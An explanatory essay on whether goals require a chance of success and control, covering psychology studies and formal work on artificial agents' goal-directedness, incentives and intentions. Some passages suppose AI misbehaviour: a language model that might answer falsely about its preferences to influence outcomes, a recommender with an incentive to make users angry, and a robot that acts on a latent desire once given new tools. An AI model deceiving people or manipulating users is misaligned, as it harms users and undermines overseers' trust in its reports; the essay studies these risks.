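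Kruglanski and colleagues also reinterpret an older study of factory workers and their union. About 80 per cent of the workers attended no union meetings. Of these, 91 per cent viewed the union favourably, but only 37 per cent thought it had improved their working conditions, compared with 69 per cent of those who attended. The absent workers may have wanted better conditions but doubted that meetings would help. But attending might also have made workers more aware of what the union had achieved.

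### Being ready to act without hope

A person may be prepared to act on a desire even if she sees no chance of satisfying it. In Kruglanski, Chernikova and colleagues, *On Motivational Readiness*, the examples include a starving person with no food in sight and a prisoner who sees no way out. They call this willingness *readiness*. If *W* is the strength of the desire and *E* is the subjective probability of satisfying it, their basic formula is:

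$$\text{readiness} = W^{\,E+1}$$

When *E* is 0, readiness equals *W*, and when *E* is 1, it equals *W*². A desire of strength 4 therefore gives a readiness of 4 with no hope of success, 8 at even odds and 16 when success is certain. Without any desire, readiness is 0 however good the odds. But if *W* is 0.5, certainty of success lowers readiness from 0.5 to 0.25, so the formula makes sense only if every real desire has a strength of at least 1.

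In this theory, forming a goal requires enough expectancy as well as enough readiness. So the farmer who pulls at the beam on top of her dog, sure that she can't lift it, could be ready to free the dog without having that as her goal. But readiness, in this theory, may never lead to action, and she is already pulling. If people act like this without any expectancy, it is harder to say what a goal adds.

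### Giving up on unattainable goals

If goals require some chance of success, people should drop them when the chance disappears. Jutta Heckhausen, Carsten Wrosch and William Fleeson (2001) studied childless women who were nearing or past the age when they could expect to have a child. The younger women were more likely to list having a child as a goal, while the older ones had largely turned to other things. This roughly fits the logicians' rule for dropping persistent goals. But an older woman may still wish very much for a child without having it as a goal.

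People differ in how easily they give up goals. In 2003 Wrosch and colleagues introduced a questionnaire about what people usually do when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, including whether they find it easy to reduce their effort and whether they can stop thinking about the goal. In three studies, including one of parents whose children had cancer, people who found it easier to give up unattainable goals, or to take up new ones, tended to report greater well-being. A meta-analysis by Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2020) found only a weak association between giving up goals and quality of life, and a somewhat stronger one for taking up new goals.

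The questionnaire's focus on difficulty raises a problem for a strict chance condition. If a goal ended by definition once a person believed success was impossible, nobody could find it hard to stop pursuing a goal she knew was unattainable, though she might find it hard to stop wanting it or to break habits formed while pursuing it. Someone who still phones clinics every week seems to be doing more than wanting, but she may not fully believe her doctors. Wrosch's questionnaire can't settle this, because it scores effort and commitment together and doesn't measure how likely a person thinks success is.

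### Overestimating one's influence

People can also form goals because they think they can influence an outcome when they can't. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer described an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others were given one. When the seller later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Langer concluded that choosing had made people feel they had some influence over pure chance.

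The price is an indirect measure of that feeling. Someone who chose her own ticket might ask more for it because she would feel foolish if she sold it and it won. In a meta-analysis of 53 experiments, Presson and Benassi (1996) found effects in the direction Langer expected. But the effects were larger when researchers asked people how well they could predict an outcome than when they asked how well they could control it, and people can predict things they can't control, such as rain.

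Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons tested the claim about choice more directly in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021). Across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, choosing among equivalent options rarely made people think a good result more likely. When it did, it was because some participants already believed the options differed. For example, someone who thinks 7 is lucky will choose it if she can, but choosing it doesn't create her belief.

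Other experiments test how well people judge their own control. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) had students judge how much pressing a button affected a light. In some conditions, the light came on just as often whether they pressed the button or not. If it came on often, students without symptoms of depression tended to claim some control, while depressed students were more accurate. In a replication, Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) did not find that people with depressive symptoms were more accurate.

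These results are compatible with a definition based on perceived control. A student who keeps pressing the useless button has the goal of turning on the light, just as the rain dancer has the goal of making it rain. But an observer can't infer from a person's goals what that person can influence.

### When a desire affects the beliefs that should stop it

Castelfranchi and Paglieri's evaluation stage works well only if beliefs are reasonably independent of desires. If wanting something makes a person think it more likely, the strongest desires may pass the evaluation when they shouldn't. Suppose a singer's evidence gives her a 0.05 chance of a career in opera, and a desire needs a chance of at least 0.1 to become a goal. If her longing raises her estimate to 0.12, the career becomes her goal, while a less eager singer with the same voice and evidence stays at 0.05 and finds another job.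 Whether each singer meets the chance condition would then depend partly on how much she wants the career.

In their paper on readiness, Kruglanski and colleagues accept that desire and expectancy affect each other. They cite William McGuire, who in 1960 had people rate how probable and how desirable various statements were. But a link between such ratings doesn't show which causes the other, since people may come to want what they think they can get as well as expect what they want.

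Experiments that vary desirability give mixed results. In a common task, a person guesses whether the next card from a pack will have a mark on it, and wins or loses money if it does. According to a meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl (2007), people guess the desirable result more often in such tasks, but there is much less evidence that desire changes their estimates of *probability*. Someone may therefore guess that the card will be marked while knowing that the odds are even. If this holds outside the laboratory, desire may distort a condition stated in probabilities less than one stated in plain beliefs about what will happen.

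Designers of formal models must decide whether to allow any such influence. Wassel and Thomason warn against mixing rules about what is desirable with rules about what is likely. Suppose a program for the farm contains the rule "at haymaking, dry weather", meaning that dry weather is desirable then. If the program treats this rule as a prediction, it will forecast a dry night because the farmer wants one, and so leave the hay in the field.

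*The role of goals in belief selection* allows desires a limited role in choosing beliefs. When an agent has no more reason to believe one thing than another, its desires and goals may break the tie. Suppose one mechanic tells the farmer that her tractor will start and another, equally reliable, tells her that it won't. If she wrongly believes that it won't start, she loses hay she could have saved, whereas wrongly believing that it will start wastes some effort. It may therefore seem better for her to believe that it will.

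But she doesn't need to believe either mechanic to try. Suppose she gives the tractor a 0.5 chance of starting, and values dry hay at 200 and the effort at −20. If the hay will get in if and only if the tractor starts, trying is worth 0.5 × 200 − 20, or 80, on average. That is reason enough to try, even if she admits she has no idea whether the engine will start. If she instead persuades herself that it will, she may also promise to lend her neighbour the tractor tomorrow, though wanting dry hay gives her no reason to think she can keep that promise.

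## How do the conditions apply to artificial agents?

Designers often describe an artificial agent with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. On this description, an agent desires an outcome if the outcome raises its utility, whether or not the agent feels anything. Psychologists can ask people what they want, but someone studying an artificial agent may have only a record of what it did. If the agent can't affect an outcome, that record may contain no sign that the agent desires it.

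### Desires that leave no trace

Suppose an agent's utility is the sum of two parts. One part, *f*, depends on things that its actions affect, *X*. The other part, *g*, depends on things that they don't affect, *Y*. The expected utility of a policy π is then:

$$E_\pi[U] = E_\pi[f(X)] + E[g(Y)]$$

The last term doesn't contain π, because the probabilities of *Y* are the same under every policy. It adds the same constant for every policy, so it can't change which one is best or by how much.

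Imagine two robots that can either move the farmer's hay or stay in the shed. The hay will be dry with a probability of 0.9 if a robot moves it and 0.05 if the robot stays in the shed. Both robots value dry hay at 100. The pasture will be wet tomorrow with a probability of 0.3, whatever they do. Robot A values a wet pasture at 50, and Robot B values it at −50.

| | Move the hay | Stay in the shed | Difference |
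|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 90 + 15 = 105 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 85 |
| Robot B | 90 − 15 = 75 | 5 − 15 = −10 | 85 |

Both robots move the hay, and both would stay in the shed if the penalty for moving it exceeded 85. An observer who varied only this penalty would never discover that the robots differ about the pasture.

Watching the robots make mistakes wouldn't help either. In a common model of imperfect choice, an agent picks action *a* with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V_a}$, where $V_a$ is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. Adding a constant *k* to every expected utility multiplies each $e^{\beta V_a}$ by the same factor, $e^{\beta k}$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

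The argument assumes that the agent uses causal probabilities and is right about what it can affect. An agent that followed evidential decision theory might choose an act because the act is evidence of the weather it wants. And if Robot A wrongly believed that a switch in the shed turned on the sprinklers, it would press the switch.

The two parts of the utility must also be separate. Suppose a robot can open the lid of a rainwater tank, which lowers its utility by 5. A full tank is worth 40, but the tank fills only if the lid is open and it rains. With a 0.3 chance of rain, opening the lid is worth 0.3 × 40 − 5, or 7, so the robot opens it. With a 0.1 chance, opening it is worth −1, so the robot leaves it shut. Its behaviour shows something about how it values rain, because rain changes what an open lid is worth. But it doesn't show whether the robot likes rain for its own sake, because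 adding 50 to the value of every rainy outcome wouldn't change its choice. When the chance of rain is 0.3, for example, this would add 15 to both options.

The parts can also interact if the agent cares about a total. Suppose the hay would earn £100, and a robot's utility is the square root of the farm's total income. The hay raises utility from 0 to 10 if the pasture earns nothing, but only from about 17.3 to 20 if the pasture earns £300. The robot would therefore put more effort into the hay when it expected the pasture to earn little, even though it couldn't affect the pasture's income.

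### Inferring goals from what an agent does

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward or utility function it is maximising. A record of the two hay robots' behaviour could show exactly how much dry hay matters to them, but nothing about how much the pasture does. If the method favoured the simplest function that fits the record, it would probably leave the pasture out, which would be wrong for both robots. The mistake would be harmless in the hayfield, but it could do harm if a designer copied the inferred function into a machine that controlled the sprinklers.

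MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a possible goal and ask how well it predicts what the agent does. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it with a probability of 0.8. They suppose that getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. For each level of success a mouse could have, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then choose the one that best predicts the real mouse, and compare it with a guess that treats both directions as equally likely. For a single choice among *n* actions, their measure is:

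$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\pi'} E_\pi[\log \pi'(a)] - \log\frac{1}{n}$$

Here π is the mouse's actual behaviour and π′ is the prediction. The best prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which makes the first term −0.50. The random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum with two actions.

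The measure implies a control condition. If the mouse can't affect its utility, every policy achieves the same level of success, so the most random policy that achieves it is to choose at random. The prediction of the mouse's behaviour is then no better than guessing at random, and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and that adding a constant to the utility function never changes the score.

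The measure has no chance condition, however. Suppose an agent can buy a free lottery ticket or do nothing, and gets utility only from winning. Buying is the only optimal action, so an agent that always buys scores 0.69, the same as the successful mouse, even if its chance of winning is one in ten million. The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuit from avoidance, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance.

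Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that measures like this can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. Their example is the mouse in a grid with no cheese, where no strategy is better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, any agent would be directed at everything it can't influence. This mouse scores 0 under the theorem, which seems to meet the objection. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. But a mouse doesn't have the goal just because it ties for the highest score, when that score is 0.

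The example shows that the score depends on the facts in the observer's model. A mouse that runs to a corner where there used to be cheese scores 0 if the model contains no cheese, just as a rain dancer would score 0 for rain. Yet the mouse's beliefs about the cheese may best explain where it runs.

In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on what it means to affect a utility function, because the mouse's choices still lead to different states along the way. The calculation gives 0 either way, as long as all the states are worth the same to the mouse. In the general schema, the black hole fails the control condition because the probability of ending up in it is 1 whatever the mouse does.

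Their worry about how to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and these descriptions can predict the same behaviour in one maze and different behaviour in another. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues might accept much of this, since they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

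Another approach is to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. In principle, such a classifier could detect Robot A's liking for wet pasture before the robot could act on it. But it learns from examples of goal-directed systems, so someone would have to show that it also recognises desires that have never affected an action.

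### When does an agent have an incentive to control something?

A designer who knows how an agent's choices affect its utility doesn't have to wait to see what the agent does. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and others for the other relevant variables.

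Their main example is a program that recommends posts and earns utility when the user clicks. The user's original opinions affect his later opinions, and so do the posts. His later opinions and the posts both affect his clicks. Everitt and colleagues ask two things about each part of this diagram:

- *Would it be useful to control?* A variable has *value of control* if the program could get more utility by choosing how that variable is set. The user's original opinions can have this, since some users are easier to please than others.
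- *Can the decision affect utility through it?* If so, there may be an *instrumental control incentive*. The original opinions can't have one, because the program's posts come too late to change them. The later opinions can.

For there to be an incentive, the diagram must have a path from the decision to the variable, and another from the variable to utility:

$$\text{decision} \rightarrow X \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

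The path makes an incentive possible, but whether there is one depends on the numbers. Suppose political posts make a user angry and other posts leave him calm. He clicks on a political post with probability 0.6 if he is angry and 0.4 if he is calm, and on any other post with probability 0.3. The program's best policy is to show him political posts, which gives an expected utility of 0.6. To test for an incentive, imagine that he still sees a political post but is calm, as he would have been after any other post. His probability of clicking falls to 0.4. Part of the program's expected utility therefore came from making him angry, so there is an incentive to control his mood.

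In symbols, if *d* is some alternative decision, the test is whether, for every optimal policy:

$$E[U_{X_d}] \neq E[U]$$

$U_{X_d}$ is the utility the program would get if *X* took the value it would have had under *d*, while the program's actual decision affected everything else as usual. If calm users had also clicked on political posts with probability 0.6, the two sides would have been equal. The program would still have made people angry, but only as a side effect.

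An earlier definition didn't require a path from the decision. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that an agent had an "intervention incentive" whenever it could gain from setting a variable however it liked. By that definition, the farmer has an incentive to change the weather. The paper counts it as a shortcoming that the definition included events an agent could not feasibly achieve. The revised definition adds a control condition, which excludes the weather.

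Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove an incentive without removing the control. In their example, the designer rewards the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but changing them no longer increases the program's reward. If the model used the user's changed preferences instead, the program would again have an incentive to change them.

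These diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and they don't require a minimum chance of success. If buying a lottery ticket affects whether an agent wins, and winning affects its utility, the diagram has a path from the decision through the win to utility, however unlikely the win. The method is therefore good at finding things a designer should check, but it doesn't rank them.

### Which outcomes does an agent intend?

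An incentive to control a variable doesn't specify which value the agent aims at. A dental patient has an incentive to control her pain, but she isn't trying to cause it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same kind of causal model to define intention for specific outcomes. An agent intends to cause an outcome if that outcome is part of its reason for choosing its policy.

One way to test whether an outcome is an agent's reason for acting is to ask whether the agent would still act if that outcome were guaranteed. Moving the hay is worthwhile for Robot A even if it takes 20 units of effort. If the hay were certain to be dry anyway, the robot would save the effort and stay in the shed, so dry hay was its reason for moving the hay. It would still move the hay if the pasture were certain to be wet, so wetting the pasture was not its reason. The same test works for the farmer who takes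 the quickest road to the vet and who, under Broersen's definition, attempts to wear out her tyres. She would take the same road if they were certain to wear out anyway, so wearing them out is not her reason for taking it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* compares its definition with an earlier one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who defined an intention to influence a variable and then an intention to bring about a particular outcome. The paper challenges the second part with the example of a recommendation algorithm whose policy would have its best possible outcome if the user fell asleep, which the algorithm can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch *only* in the case where he falls asleep. The paper argues that this is backwards, because a lucky accident can be the best outcome for an agent without being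 what it was trying to bring about.

### Intentions as probabilities

Causal models require someone to know how the agent's world works. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates intentions from observations of trained agents in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup. A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits, collects the soup in a dish and delivers it.

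A *policy graph* is a map of what an agent usually does and what usually happens next. This one was built from 1,500 recorded games of up to 400 steps, with each moment described by a few facts, such as what the agent was holding and whether the soup was ready. For each situation, the graph records how often each action and next situation followed.

A human observer proposes desires that might explain the behaviour. Each consists of a type of situation and an action that would fulfil the desire there. To deliver soup, for example, an agent must be holding soup in front of the service counter and then hand it over. The strength of an intention is the probability that the agent will fulfil the desire from where it is now:

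$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\,P(a_d \mid \text{last situation on } p)$$

The sum covers every path *p* from the current situation *s* to one where the agent could fulfil desire *d*, and $a_d$ is the action that would fulfil it. If an agent holding soup has a 0.8 chance of reaching the counter and a 0.9 chance of handing the soup over once it gets there, its intention to deliver soup has a strength of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

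The observer also sets a *commitment threshold*, the minimum strength an intention must have to be attributed to the agent. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. In the best case, with a threshold of 0.5, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues could attribute an intention to an agent 77 per cent of the time, and these intentions had a 91 per cent chance of fulfilment. In a different kitchen, they could attribute intentions to agents that specialised in delivering soup only about 15 per cent of the time, because those agents seemed idle for most of the game.

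They also tested an agent that chose its actions at random. It very rarely had an intention by their definition, but was likely to fulfil the ones it had, because random actions eventually succeed in some situations. A high probability of success is therefore not enough to show that an agent is aiming at something. MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because a uniformly random agent always scores 0.

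The threshold also gives odd results when an agent depends on its partner. In one game, an agent was stuck for about 80 steps because its partner hadn't passed a plate over the counter, and the method found no intention during that time. A person in that position would probably say she still had the goal of serving soup and was waiting for a plate.

The method uses the probability that the agent *will* act. The farmer usually puts off mending her gate, so with a threshold of 0.5, an observer would miss her intention until she started work, even on the day she made up her mind. That may be acceptable for prediction. To explain a particular action, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also calculate how much it raises the chance of fulfilling a desire. They note that someone might enter a lottery for the money despite the low chance of winning, and they allow such an action to count as a gamble.

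### Preferences and goals in language models

A language model can answer questions about what it wants, so researchers can ask which of two outcomes it prefers as well as watch how it acts. For example, they can ask whether it prefers rain in Lima or rain in Quito tomorrow. The answer won't affect the weather in either city, so by the constant-utility argument, even a strong preference about the weather gives the model no reason to report that preference correctly. Its answer must come from something else, such as training to report its preferences honestly or patterns in the text it learned from.

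Asking a model in different words which of two outcomes it prefers can show whether its answers are stable, and comparing many pairs can show whether they form a consistent ranking. Such a ranking, if stable, would be some evidence of desire in the broad sense, but it wouldn't show that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. If the model believes that people will act on its answers, answering becomes a way to affect what happens, and the model might answer falsely to get what it wants.

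Tests of goal-directedness instead give a model something it can achieve. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Tom Everitt and others proposed in 2025 to separate a model's willingness to use its abilities from the abilities themselves. The researchers first estimate the model's abilities in controlled conditions. They then work out how well it would do on a larger task if it made the best use of those abilities, and compare this with its actual performance.

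Suppose a task requires a model to gather information and then carry out a plan. In separate tests, it succeeds at the first part with probability 0.9 and at the second with probability 0.8. If the parts are independent, it should complete the whole task with probability 0.72. If it succeeds only half the time, it may not be making full use of its abilities, or it may be bad at combining the two parts, which the separate tests didn't measure.

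Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory deal with cases such as a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. The stone can do no better than stay where it is, so staying there isn't a failure to pursue the cheese, but it isn't evidence that the stone wants cheese either.

Questions about outcomes beyond a model's influence can measure only its stated preferences, while tests on achievable tasks measure how fully it pursues a goal, usually one that the researchers gave it. A model could do well on the tasks but give no stable answers to the questions, or it could state strong preferences about the world but make little effort at any task.

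### Must a goal be achievable?

Some recent accounts place the conditions of chance and control outside the definition of a goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as an agent's preferences among distributions of experiences, where each distribution gives the probabilities of the experiences the agent might have. If someone cares only about reaching the park, all the routes that get her there are equally good. If she also wants coffee, her goal separates the routes that pass a café from those that don't. The definition doesn't require her to be able to affect what she ranks. She could also rank sunny walks above rainy ones, but this wouldn't help her choose between routes with the same weather.

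*On Goal-Models*, an essay from February 2026, describes a goal as a model of how an agent wants the world to be, much as a belief is a model of how the agent thinks the world is. The essay calls this idea "fairly inchoate". Unlike a utility function, a goal-model makes sense of moving closer to a goal. A rocket fixed on a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself when it isn't, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. A chief executive can steer a company in a similar way.

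A school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it. The essay suggests that she must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. She may still have some control in the general schema's sense, since one plan could give her a better chance than another. To steer, she must also be able to tell whether she is getting closer and correct her course. Having a goal-model requires neither kind of control, so the farmer could have one in which it rains.

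*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts any desired state of the world as a goal, but puts conditions on being *in control*. It defines someone as in control if she can "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. Travelling faster than light doesn't meet these conditions because it is physically impossible. Winning the lottery without cheating is possible, but nobody can do it reliably. The sun will rise whatever anyone does, so nobody is in control of that either.

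The definition sets two standards for chance, requiring that a goal be plausible when an agent sets it and that the agent then achieve it reliably. A scientist with a 10 per cent chance of winning a grant might meet the first standard but not the second. Chin and colleagues don't give a number for either, because they think both depend on context. For equipment, reliability might mean working 95 per cent of the time, but they doubt that a number can fully describe success at producing good art.

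Their condition about foregone conclusions is less clear. They apply it to anything that happens reliably if nobody acts, but they explain the sunrise with a different test, that it would happen whatever anyone reasonably did. Suppose a household robot's goal is to leave a vase unbroken. This is a foregone conclusion by the first test, because doing nothing achieves it, but not by the second, because the robot could knock the vase over. The general schema matches the second test and gives the robot almost complete control. The difference matters for artificial agents because there are many things people want them to avoid doing.

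Chin and colleagues apply their definition mainly to people and institutions. They argue that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the court may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no machine is deciding its cases. They also accept that an AI system can set its own goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

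The example of a moon landing shows how a goal can become attainable. For most of history, nobody could plausibly plan to send a person to the moon, however much they wanted to, but by the middle of the twentieth century people could.

### When a system gains new abilities

If a goal is a desire that meets conditions of chance and control, a desire can become a goal without getting stronger. Suppose the farmer connects both hay robots to the sprinklers. Turning the sprinklers on costs 5 and makes the pasture certain to be wet. Robot A gains 0.7 × 50 − 5, or 30, by turning them on, while Robot B would lose 40. The robots had behaved identically until then, but on the first night only Robot A waters the pasture.

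This follows from the definitions and doesn't depend on an experiment. If the conditions concern perceived control, a change in belief can be enough to change an agent's goals, as it was for the woman who thought her door was locked. Robot A would have a new goal if it wrongly came to believe it was connected to the sprinklers.

Whether real systems have desires they cannot yet act on is a separate question. Training may reward an agent for something without making the agent want it, and rewards for outcomes the agent can affect may not determine what it wants for outcomes it cannot affect. Humans give some reason to think that desires can extend beyond past opportunities, since some people try to influence events on the other side of the world or centuries ahead, which their distant ancestors could not do. But this doesn't show that trained machines will develop in the same way.

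The Overcooked results can't settle this. The agents' abilities varied between kitchens, but the researchers trained new agents for each kitchen, so a difference in behaviour could come from the training rather than the abilities. The experiment with Italian students and a thriller is closer to what is needed, because researchers changed only the students' chance of seeing the film.

A direct test would keep an artificial agent's training fixed. Researchers would record its stated preferences about an outcome it couldn't affect, then give it a tool for affecting that outcome, without mentioning those preferences again. In some trials the tool would work, and in others the agent would only believe that it did. If the earlier answers predicted how the agent used the tool, that would suggest a desire had become a goal. If they didn't, the agent might only have learned to give those answers.
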